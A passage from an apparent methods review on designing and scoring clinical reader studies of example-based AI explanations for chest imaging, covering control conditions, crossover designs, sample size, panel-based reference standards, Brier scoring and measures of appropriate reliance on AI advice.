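The comparison of E with A can mislead if readers can get the diagnosis from the labels of the retrieved cases alone. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine readers diagnosed skin lesions with an average accuracy of 62.2% unaided and 84.9% with six retrieved images. But the most common label among the six was correct 89% of the time, so a reader who ignored the images and always chose that label would have scored above the 84.9% average.

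Condition E prevents this by showing equally many cases of each diagnosis. The labels still narrow the choice to two diseases, which helps when a radiologist might otherwise consider ten. A version of condition A that names the two diseases without showing images would measure how much the names alone help.

F has a similar problem, since it tells physicians the AI's second choice and C does not. The simplest remedy is to print "pneumonia, then heart failure" in every condition with AI advice, so that F and C differ only in their images. The number of images should also stay the same, as in Nguyen and colleagues' bird experiment, where both displays had five photographs. Nguyen and colleagues caution that seeing several possible answers could reduce people's confidence enough to harm their decisions, especially when time is short. The staff of an emergency department would want to know how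 often the rival cases made a physician abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Varying the advice and the explanation separately

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for separating the correctness of advice from the correctness of its explanation. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with advice and a heat map, 20 with advice and a written explanation, and 20 with advice and both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

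A real model produced the advice and the explanations, and the researchers selected the cases so that 70% of the advice was right. Three radiologists judged the advice and rated from 1 to 7 how much of the information in each explanation was factually correct. Kayser and colleagues then sorted the explanations into four kinds:

| | Explanation less correct | Explanation more correct |
|---|---|---|
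| Advice right | confusing | convincing |
| Advice wrong | revealing | misleading |

In one misleading case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the lungs' air sacs. The model's explanations received high ratings, and participants were more likely to agree with the wrong advice when they saw the explanations.

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants given only written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those given both text and heat maps, and 6.2 points less accurate than those given only heat maps. Participants given both were more accurate than those given unexplained advice when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Kayser and colleagues report this gain as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another, so its size is uncertain. It remained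 significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, but some of the other differences did not.

Participants liked the written explanations best. They estimated that the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate by design.

### What would change for past cases

A written explanation can be factually wrong, for instance if it describes fluid at the base of a lung that contains none. A past X-ray shown as an example includes no such description, though it may be mislabeled or a poor match. The radiologists in the studies above agreed only moderately about similarity, with a kappa of about 0.5, so a rating of each example's correctness would depend heavily on who gave it.

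Researchers can compare examples by the rule that selected them instead of by their rating. They assign the rule at random, so that some physicians see an X-ray with its neighbours and others see the same X-ray with placebo examples. This would improve on Kayser's study in one respect. Each X-ray in that study came with whatever explanation the model had produced, so X-rays with poor explanations may also have been harder to read. Comparing them with unexplained readings of the same X-rays removes much of this problem, but random assignment would address it directly.

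The rule can also have more than two settings. One group might see the four closest cases, another the cases ranked 50th to 53rd, and a third the placebo. If the effect on decisions weakens steadily from the first group to the third, the model's measure of similarity probably matters to physicians. A separate panel can still rate how similar the cases look, but the main result won't depend on its ratings.

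The ChestAId researchers wrote their advice by hand, so they could attach both right and wrong advice to the same X-ray. Made-up wrong advice is harder to support with real neighbours. If the model gives a collapsed lung a very low probability for this patient, even the most similar case of collapsed lung in the case base may look nothing like the X-ray, and physicians will easily reject the advice. The model's real mistakes come with more convincing neighbours, so a study should use those. But they are scarce, so a study that needs 60 errors from a model that is wrong 10% of the time has to start with about 600 cases whose diagnoses are known.

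### Order, memory and learning

The most direct plan is for every physician to read every case in every condition. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* calls this a factorial or fully crossed design, and notes that it is the most efficient one for a given number of readers and cases. But physicians may remember cases they have already read, so researchers leave a washout period between readings of the same case, often at least a month according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*.

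Having each physician read every case under every condition is manageable with two conditions. *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases* tested 18 readers with and without an aid for comparing old and new CT scans. Nine started with the aid and nine without it, and each reader waited more than 30 days before the other session. With six conditions and the same gap between sessions, each physician would read every case six times over at least five months.

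Rotating the case sets through the conditions avoids this. Researchers divide the cases into six sets and the physicians into six groups. Group 1 reads set 1 unaided, set 2 with the diagnosis only, and so on through the conditions. Group 2 reads set 1 with the diagnosis only and set 2 with neighbours, and each later group shifts by one more condition. Every set then appears in every condition, but no physician sees the same patient twice. Kayser and colleagues spread their 80 X-rays over four conditions similarly.

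Physicians can still get faster or more tired during a study that uses a washout or a rotation. If the aided readings always come last, as in Röhrich's study, improvement from practice can look like an effect of the tool. Kayser and colleagues randomised the order of conditions for each participant and required three-minute breaks. Participants still got faster over the hour, but slowed down briefly whenever a new kind of explanation appeared. A few practice cases at the start of each condition, excluded from the analysis, would keep that slowdown out of the results. Kayser and colleagues also told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next.

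Examples create a further problem because physicians can learn from them. Suppose physicians are 60% accurate unaided and 70% accurate with neighbours, and that seeing neighbours raises their later unaided accuracy by 4 points. Physicians who start unaided improve by 10 points with neighbours, but those who start with neighbours later score 64% unaided, a difference of only 6 points. If half start each way, the average difference is 8 points, which understates the true effect of 10. The placebo condition would also teach physicians something, so this bias may be smaller when comparing C with D.

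Researchers can check for learning by comparing only the first condition each physician worked in, which no earlier examples could have influenced. They can also end the study with a set of new X-rays that everyone reads unaided. For trainees, better scores on that last set would themselves be a benefit. With either method, participants should not learn the correct diagnoses until the study is over, or the feedback will teach them more than the examples do.

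### Should physicians answer before they see the AI's advice?

Some studies record an unaided answer for every case and then let the reader revise it. In *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs*, five radiologists and two residents scored an ordinary chest X-ray for signs of a fungal infection, then scored it again in the same session with a version that made the bones fainter. This design needs no washout period between readings and shows exactly which answers changed. In a study of AI advice, it shows whether a physician who answers pneumonia switched from heart failure after seeing the advice or would have said pneumonia anyway.

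But the second answer also benefits from a second look. A physician may notice a broken rib simply because the X-ray stayed on the screen for another 20 seconds. If every condition includes a first answer, the extra time affects them all, and B can serve as the control for C. Physicians in condition A then also need a second look, without any new information.

Asking for a first answer may also change how physicians use explanations. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep-medicine professionals to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Participants got the AI's help either from the start or as a check after their own first pass. When the help came as a check, median performance at identifying individual awakenings was about 30% better with explained help than with unexplained help. Most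 participants still preferred help from the start, which was also faster. The study was small and its explanations were not past cases, but it suggests that results from one workflow may not apply to the other.

The study should therefore copy the workflow the hospital plans for the tool. If the AI's diagnosis will already be on the screen when the radiologist opens the X-ray, requiring radiologists to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's would probably make the examples look safer than they are. A compromise is to require this first diagnosis from a random half of the physicians and compare their final diagnoses with those of the other half.

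### Trainees or specialists?

Kayser and colleagues chose doctors and students who knew enough not to depend wholly on the AI but would still pay attention to its advice. They screened applicants with three test X-rays. They argue that such tools are most useful to people with medical training who are not experts in the task, especially where specialists are scarce. The earlier study by Gaube and colleagues fits this view, since Kraft and colleagues report that explanations did not significantly help its experienced experts.

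A study with trainees is therefore more likely to find an effect, but a hospital's specialists may not respond the same way. In the ChestAId experiment, explanations and stated confidence affected radiologists and other physicians differently. A study with specialists would also need harder cases.

A study that includes both trainees and specialists may still be too small to show that examples help trainees more. Researchers have to compare the effect in one group with the effect in the other, and both estimates are uncertain. With two equal groups, this takes about four times as many readings as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Most teams will do better to focus on the group that will use the tool, and to use a smaller second group to find ideas for the next study.

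The readers within a group should also vary as much as the tool's future users will. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* included nine residents among its 17 readers because the researchers expected residents to differ from one another more than senior readers do.

### Readers and cases are both samples

If five radiologists in a study improve with examples, a hospital wants to know whether its own radiologists would also improve, and with future patients. Multi-reader multi-case analysis treats the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends multi-reader multi-case studies for testing new technology.

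When every reader reads every case, the uncertainty of a measured effect has roughly three parts:

variance = reader variation / number of readers + case variation / number of cases + remaining chance / number of readings

Reader variation is how much the effect of the examples differs from one physician to the next, and case variation is how much it differs from one patient to the next. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between readers and 15 points between cases. With 220 readers and eight cases, the reader and case parts of the variance add up to 100/220 + 225/8 = 28.6, which gives a standard error of 5.3 points. With 40 readers and 80 cases, they add up to 100/40 + 225/80 = 5.3, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The second study is more than twice as precise with fewer than a fifth of the readers, because adding readers does not reduce the variance that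 comes from having only eight cases.

The ChestAId experiment had 220 readers and eight X-rays. When the advice was right, readers were 7.5 points more accurate with boxes than with prototypes. If every reading counted as independent, the plausible range for this gap would be about 4 to 11 points. A rough calculation that treats the eight X-rays as a sample widens it to about 1 to 13 points.

Leaving out the variation between readers can also create false confidence. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five readers rated the quality of CT images made with different software. At full dose, two questions showed a significant difference when the analysis applied only to those five people, but neither difference was significant when the analysis treated them as a sample of radiologists. The researchers had chosen the narrower analysis because they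 had so few readers, which is reasonable but limits the conclusion to those five.

Small groups of readers are common. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of published studies, reports a median of six readers, with fewer than ten in 69% of studies. The mammography study quotes advice from Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more, when the aim is to generalise to other readers and cases. That minimum is for the statistics, and four readers would be far too few to measure how often physicians follow wrong advice.

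### How many readings does the study need?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent readings in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

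In the ChestAId experiment, when the advice was right, accuracy was 85.3% with prototypes and 92.8% with boxes. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 270 readings per group, and the experiment had more than twice as many. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 26.1% with prototypes and 23.6% with boxes. Detecting that difference would take about 4,700 readings per group, but the experiment had 238 and 191. Even if all readings were independent, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more.

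A new study should aim to detect the smallest difference that would change a hospital's choice of display. If that is a rise from 25% to 35% in correct diagnoses when the advice is wrong, about 330 independent readings per group are enough. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take 4,700, but few hospitals would choose one display over another for a difference that small.

Readings by the same physician are not independent, however. A physician who trusts the AI on one case will probably trust it on the next, so ten readings from one person provide less information than one reading from each of ten people. When separate groups of physicians work in each condition, the required number grows by the factor

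1 + (m − 1) × within-reader correlation

where m is the number of readings per physician. The correlation is 0 if a physician's success on one case has no relation to success on another, and 1 if the physician gets either everything right or everything wrong. With ten readings each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Independent readings per group | Readings per group, ten per physician | Physicians per group |
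|---|---|---|---|
| 85.3% and 92.8% | 270 | 510 | 51 |
| 25% and 35% | 330 | 620 | 62 |
| 23.6% and 26.1% | 4,700 | 8,900 | 890 |

Only readings with the relevant kind of advice count towards these totals. If 30% of the advice is wrong, a physician has to read about 33 cases to provide ten readings with wrong advice.

Giving each physician more cases reduces the number of physicians needed, but with diminishing returns. For the rise from 25% to 35%, doubling the readings with wrong advice from 10 to 20 per physician reduces the group from 62 physicians to 47. Doubling them again reduces it only to 40, and no number of cases would bring it below 33.

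It is hard to know what correlation to assume, because published studies rarely report it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI for finding lung nodules, found that none of its studies reported within-reader correlations, and warns that its margins of error are probably too narrow as a result. Kayser and colleagues publish the variances from their statistical model, 0.059 for participants and 0.295 for X-rays. On that model's scale, a single answer has a chance variance of about 3.29, so the within-reader correlation is 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.295 + 3.29), or about 0.016. The variance between X-rays was five times the variance between participants, which is another reason to collect more cases.

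A correlation of 0.016 would lower the requirement from 62 physicians to about 38, but that correlation is probably too low for readings with wrong advice. The model gives each participant one overall level of skill. Someone who accepts all advice does well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, and these results partly cancel out in a single figure. The correlation could be much higher among readings with wrong advice alone, and a pilot study can estimate it. Kayser and colleagues ran four pilots and used the results to simulate the experiment, which led them to aim for 80 participants. Simulation is also better than the formulas above because it can include variation between cases.

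The rotation described earlier needs fewer physicians than the table suggests, because each physician works in every condition and general differences in skill don't affect the comparison. But it takes more of each physician's time, since six conditions with 33 cases each come to about 200 X-rays. That is more than two hours of reading at the 36 to 43 seconds per X-ray that Kayser's participants took. Testing four comparisons instead of one also raises the risk of a chance finding, and a simple correction for this requires about 40% more readings.

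A team with less time or money could keep only conditions B (diagnosis only), C (the neighbours) and D (the placebo). This would take about 100 X-rays per physician and still show whether examples help and whether it matters which ones the model picks. F would be the next condition to add, because the bird experiments suggest that showing cases of the rival diagnosis helps people catch the AI's mistakes.

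## How should answers be scored when the right diagnosis is uncertain?

Researchers have to decide which of the physicians' diagnoses were right. Westphalen's five raters all named the same most likely disease for only 12 of their 44 patients, so an answer key for such scans would be open to dispute. How researchers handle this uncertainty can change a study's conclusion.

### Tissue, panels and split votes

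The strongest reference standard is evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone read the scan, such as a tissue sample, a laboratory test or years of follow-up. For patients without such evidence, researchers can ask a panel of specialists who take no other part in the study, and treat the majority's diagnosis as correct. If the panel disagrees, researchers can instead give partial credit for the less popular diagnoses. With partial credit, they can claim the least about what the patient has, because the scores reflect specialists' opinions, but they avoid presenting a close vote as fact.

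Panellists should have more information than the readers, such as the full medical history and later scans. They should vote separately before any discussion, so that one confident colleague doesn't sway the others.

However, the panellists must not see the AI's diagnosis or its examples. Suppose an AI diagnoses usual interstitial pneumonia in a patient who actually has hypersensitivity pneumonitis. Six of ten panellists would recognise hypersensitivity pneumonitis from the scan and the history. If they also see the AI's diagnosis with four convincing past cases, three of the six may switch to the AI's diagnosis, making the majority wrong. The study would then give credit to readers misled by the same four cases and mark down those who made the correct diagnosis, so the examples would appear helpful just because they were persuasive.

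Follow-up can have the same problem. If the patient's own doctors saw the AI's diagnosis and accepted it, the final diagnosis in the medical record may repeat it.

### Six votes against three

Suppose six of ten panellists say usual interstitial pneumonia, three say hypersensitivity pneumonitis and one says a third disease. A reader first answers hypersensitivity pneumonitis, then changes to usual interstitial pneumonia after seeing the examples.

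| Scoring rule | Before the examples | After the examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the panel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the panel | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Majority scoring counts the change as correcting a plain error, even though three specialists gave the same answer the reader started with. Scoring by panel share gives a smaller gain, because the reader's credit is the chance that a randomly chosen panellist would agree with them.

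The difference between majority and panel-share scoring matters most when the vote is close. If the panel had split five to four, with one vote for the third disease, the reader's change would still gain a full point under majority scoring, but only 0.1 under panel-share scoring. If one panellist then moved from the larger group to the smaller one, the same change would lose a full point under majority scoring and 0.1 under panel-share scoring.

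Scoring answers by panel share makes scores look low. For example, nobody can score more than 0.6 on this patient. A study should therefore report the highest possible average next to the readers' average. If the largest share averages 0.75 across all patients, readers who average 0.70 are doing almost as well as the method allows.

### Asking for probabilities

A single diagnosis hides how sure the reader is. Researchers can instead ask for a probability for each disease and apply the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting:

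score = sum over all diagnoses of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect answer to 2 for complete certainty about a wrong diagnosis. When only the panel's votes are available, researchers can score the answer against each panellist's diagnosis and average the results.

The table shows the same reader's answer before seeing the examples and two possible answers afterwards. The probabilities are for usual interstitial pneumonia, hypersensitivity pneumonitis and the third disease, in that order.

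| Stated probabilities | Score if usual interstitial pneumonia is correct | If hypersensitivity pneumonitis is correct | If the third disease is correct | Average over the ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.86 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| After, cautious: 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| After, certain: 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

Both answers given after the examples favour usual interstitial pneumonia, so majority scoring and panel shares would treat them alike. Under the quadratic score, the cautious reader has improved but the certain reader has got worse. This distinction is useful for testing examples because four similar cases with the same label could easily make a physician too sure of a diagnosis that is only somewhat more likely than the alternative.

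The quadratic score also gives readers a reason to be honest. A reader who believes the cautious probabilities can expect a score of 0.54 by stating them and a worse score of 0.80 by claiming certainty. No answer can average less than 0.54 against this panel, because that much of the score comes from the panellists' disagreement with one another.

The share of panellists who vote for a diagnosis can differ from the probability that the patient has the disease. If all ten panellists considered usual interstitial pneumonia 60% likely, they would all vote for it, and a reader who claimed certainty would get a perfect score. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the panellists for probabilities too, and using the average instead of the share of votes.

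### A different panel gives a different score

A panel is also only a sample of specialists. If 60% of all specialists favoured one diagnosis, more than a third of randomly chosen panels of ten would give it five votes or fewer.

van Assen, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, examined how much the choice of radiologists matters. Six chest radiologists, each with at least ten years of experience, graded 1,208 X-rays of 397 patients with COVID-19. They called an X-ray normal, mild, moderate or severe, mainly by how much of the worse lung looked abnormal. The boundary between mild and moderate was 25% of that lung, and the boundary between moderate and severe was 50%.

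All six chose the same grade for only 220 X-rays (18%). They were unanimous on 31% of the X-rays with a median grade of normal but 4% of those with a median grade of moderate (calculated from the published counts). Most disagreements were small, with the highest and lowest grades one step apart for 59% of the X-rays. One radiologist graded the whole set again four months later and gave the same grade to 69% of the X-rays, so even a standard set by one person would have changed over time.

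van Assen and colleagues then scored each radiologist against the median grade of five colleagues. For every grade, at least one radiologist matched fewer than half of the X-rays that the colleagues had placed there. Scores also shifted with the choice of colleagues, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. The size of that shift is somewhat uncertain, because leaving one radiologist out of six gives only one possible set of five, and the article doesn't fully explain how it formed the others. The study scored radiologists, not an AI or its examples, but any reader's score depends on the standard in the same way.

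When a study scores two displays against the same panel's answers, the choice of panel can still affect the comparison if one display pushes readers in a particular direction. Two of the six radiologists tended to grade the disease as more severe than their colleagues did, and two as less severe. If a set of examples led readers to choose "severe" more often, their scores would improve against a panel dominated by the stricter pair, but might fall against one dominated by the more lenient pair. Researchers should therefore choose the panel before the study begins, then repeat the analysis with each panellist left out in turn. If the benefit of the examples disappears without one particular panellist, researchers shouldn't rely on it.

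### When the whole panel is wrong

A unanimous panel can still be wrong, and neither panel shares nor probabilities can reveal an error that every panellist makes. All five of Westphalen's raters saw honeycombing in the woman whose scarring probably came from rheumatoid arthritis. A panel that knew only her scan might well have agreed on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis.

Researchers should therefore also report results for the independently verified patients alone. They can learn more by having the panel diagnose those patients too, without seeing the biopsy results, and scoring the readers against both the panel and the biopsies. Suppose examples raise readers' agreement with the panel from 60% to 72% on these patients, but raise their agreement with the biopsies only from 58% to 59%. The examples have then made readers think more like the panel without making them noticeably more accurate.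 Both calculations use the same patients, so the difference can't be due to one set of cases being harder.

The study can't rely on verified patients alone, because doctors mostly biopsy people whose diagnosis is in doubt. If examples help on verified patients but not on the others, the reason could be the type of patient or the quality of the standard used for scoring. Only readings scored against both standards can help separate the two.

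### Who changed whose mind?

Accuracy alone doesn't show how readers used the AI's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for studies in which people answer first, see the advice and then answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often readers correct their own error by taking right advice:

relative AI reliance = readings with a wrong first answer, right advice and a right final answer ÷ all readings with a wrong first answer and right advice

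Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = readings with a right first answer, wrong advice and a right final answer ÷ all readings with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures range from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. They exclude readings in which the AI confirmed the reader's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the reader relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

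In this invented example, readers judge 100 X-rays with each of two displays. One shows neighbours from the predicted diagnosis only, and the other also shows neighbours from a rival diagnosis.

| First answer | AI advice | Readings | Right at the end, predicted diagnosis only | Right at the end, both diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 8 |
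| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 74 | 74 |

Accuracy is 74% whether the display shows neighbours from the predicted diagnosis only or from both diagnoses. Showing only the predicted diagnosis leads readers to follow the AI too easily, with relative AI reliance at 16/20 (80%) and relative self-reliance at 8/20 (40%). When the display shows both, relative AI reliance is 40% and relative self-reliance is 80%, because readers become too reluctant to learn from the AI.

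These patterns would matter if the AI's accuracy changed. The AI in the table is right 70% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and readers behaved the same way, they would score about 87% with neighbours from the predicted diagnosis and 79% with neighbours from both, worse than the AI alone in either case. This assumes that readers on their own are right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right.

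Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong for half of them. Some people also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, but nobody saw past cases. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with highlights and 29.6% without them (p = 0.05). Neither relative self-reliance (69.5% with highlights, 71.9% without) nor final accuracy (56.3% and 53.9%) differed significantly. Measuring only final accuracy would therefore have missed the change in how people used correct advice.

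They argue that people did not simply follow the AI more often, because relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. But it did fall slightly, and their data are too imprecise to rule out that people were simply following the AI more often. People also do little better than chance on this task, so the percentages are weak evidence about physicians.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment with bird photographs that did include examples. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 percentage points higher when explanations included examples than when they only marked features. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 points lower with examples than with no explanation. The two results have different comparison groups and very wide margins, but they are consistent with the earlier bird experiments, in which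 lay people who saw neighbours from the predicted species accepted most wrong labels.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used Schemmer's approach. Another ten used a broader definition of overreliance that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the reader had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. In the table, readers who saw only the predicted diagnosis over-relied in 22 of 30 readings (73%) by the broader definition and in 12 of 20 (60%) by Schemmer's. Raees and Papangelis list explanations by example among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance, but they cite only three studies for this. Also, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people.

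A combined figure can also hide how people responded to right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the gain isn't evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. Researchers should report both of Schemmer's measures and the number of readings used to calculate each.

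That number is often small. In the table, each measure uses only 20 of the 100 readings. A physician who reads 30 X-rays might never receive wrong advice after a right first answer, and relative self-reliance would then be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Pooling the readings of all physicians avoids this, as long as the analysis still accounts for differences between them.

Comparing trainees with specialists on these measures is also risky. The cases that specialists get wrong at first are probably harder than the ones trainees get wrong, so the two groups' figures for relative AI reliance would be based on different patients.

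### Reliance on advice that may or may not be right

Both measures require researchers to know whether the reader's first answer and the AI's advice were right. If the AI advises usual interstitial pneumonia for the patient with the six-to-three vote, and the reader switches to it from hypersensitivity pneumonitis, the switch counts as a corrected error under majority scoring. If a biopsy later shows hypersensitivity pneumonitis, the same switch was overreliance. The panel's mistake would then have added a false success to relative AI reliance and left a failure out of relative self-reliance.

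Random mistakes make careful readers look less careful than they are. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, and readers take right advice 80% of the time and resist wrong advice 80% of the time. If the standard is wrong for a random 15% of patients, and right and wrong advice are equally common among the readings that count, relative AI reliance will come out as

0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% = 71%

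and so will relative self-reliance.

Mistakes that the panel shares with the AI are worse, because they can make harmful examples look helpful. This is a real risk with a model trained on radiologists' labels, since it may have learned their habits too. If the panel and the AI both call the woman's arthritis-related scarring idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a reader who suspected arthritis but dropped the idea after seeing the examples will appear to have corrected an error.

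Scorers can use a divided panel's votes to split each reading between the two measures. The six-to-three patient would count as 0.6 of a chance to correct an error and 0.3 of a chance to keep a right answer. The remaining 0.1 counts toward neither measure because, if the patient has the third disease, both the reader and the AI were wrong. A reader who switches scores 0.6 out of 0.6 on relative AI reliance and 0 out of 0.3 on relative self-reliance. The results are only approximate because this method treats votes as probabilities, which they are not.

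It is safer to calculate the reliance measures only from patients whose diagnosis has been verified. For patients with only a panel's opinion, a study can report how often readers moved towards the AI's diagnosis or stayed with their own, and how each choice changed the readers' panel-share scores. Nobody has to declare a disputed diagnosis right to calculate those figures.

### Ratings of helpfulness, trust and preference

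Researchers can avoid the problem of an uncertain diagnosis by asking physicians what they think of the examples. Ratings can show whether physicians understand a display, find it tiring or would be willing to use it. This is important because examples can't help physicians who won't use them. But ratings don't measure whether the examples improved a diagnosis.

Stated trust predicts behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI also tended to follow more of its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Stated reliance was more weakly correlated with how often they used the AI's explanations, at 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

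In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow correct advice, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong. People with higher trust scores could therefore make better or worse decisions, depending on how often the AI is wrong.

Medical studies of explanations still often rely on opinions from small groups. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a real AI model. Of these, 58 used explanations that showed how important different features were to the AI's output, and only ten used prototypes or similar example cases. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants. The review excludes simulated AI, so it doesn't cover studies that used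 invented advice, such as the ChestAId experiment.

Two studies from 2026 show how favourable ratings can coexist with poor or unchanged decisions. Neither tested explanations by example.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people about explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. They call the participants physicians, although 15% were medical students and only 12% worked in radiology. Participants compared eight displays made from boxes, heatmaps, written reports and chatbot conversations, as well as a diagnosis with no explanation. A box combined with a report got the best ratings, including 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.88 for being usable in practice. Yet 32% of the diagnoses that participants made with this display were wrong, and another 20% were partly wrong.

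The survey deliberately made half of the AI's diagnoses wrong, so the error rate would probably be lower in a hospital. Each display came with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, which is too few to rank the displays by the errors they caused. The favourite display's score of 3.82 for speed was the participants' opinion of whether it would save time, not a measurement of how long they took.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists to judge how far lung cancer had spread in three patients each. PET-CT combines an ordinary CT with a scan showing where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, which tends to collect in tumours. The radiologists first gave their own answer, then could revise it after seeing a simulated AI's recommendation and again after seeing an explanation. Each radiologist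 saw a different kind of explanation for each patient: a heatmap, a plot of the features the AI had supposedly learned, or a decision tree.

The radiologists said that all three kinds of explanation would make them more likely to adopt the system than one without explanations, with median ratings between 4 and 5 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. But in about 30 readings, an explanation changed the recorded stage only once. The explanations might still have helped by reassuring radiologists who were already right, but the ratings measured willingness to use the system, not benefit to patients. The ten participants' initials also match those of ten of the article's authors, which is a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm.

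The test of usefulness was too easy to pass. Baskerville and colleagues compared the ratings with 1, the lowest point on a five-point scale, which meant the explanation gave no useful information. Nobody could give a lower rating, so ten scores of 2 would also have produced the p-value of 0.001 they report for heatmaps. The actual medians were 3.5 for heatmaps and 4 for the other two kinds. Comparing the ratings with the middle of the scale would have been more informative.

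Their interviews also show how a good explanation can get a low rating. When the feature plots exposed flaws in the AI's reasoning, radiologists often blamed the explanation instead of the AI. The same could happen with examples. A radiologist who sees that the nearest neighbours look nothing like the patient may call them unhelpful, even though the mismatch has just prevented a wrong diagnosis.

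Ratings are more useful when researchers collect them for every case and compare each one with what happened in that case. If physicians find examples equally helpful whether the AI's advice is right or wrong, their ratings don't indicate when they should trust it. If they give low ratings to examples that stopped them from making an error, the hospital may need to explain the purpose of the display better before dropping it. When changing the display alters diagnoses but not ratings, as in the ChestAId experiment, the choice of display should be based on the diagnoses.
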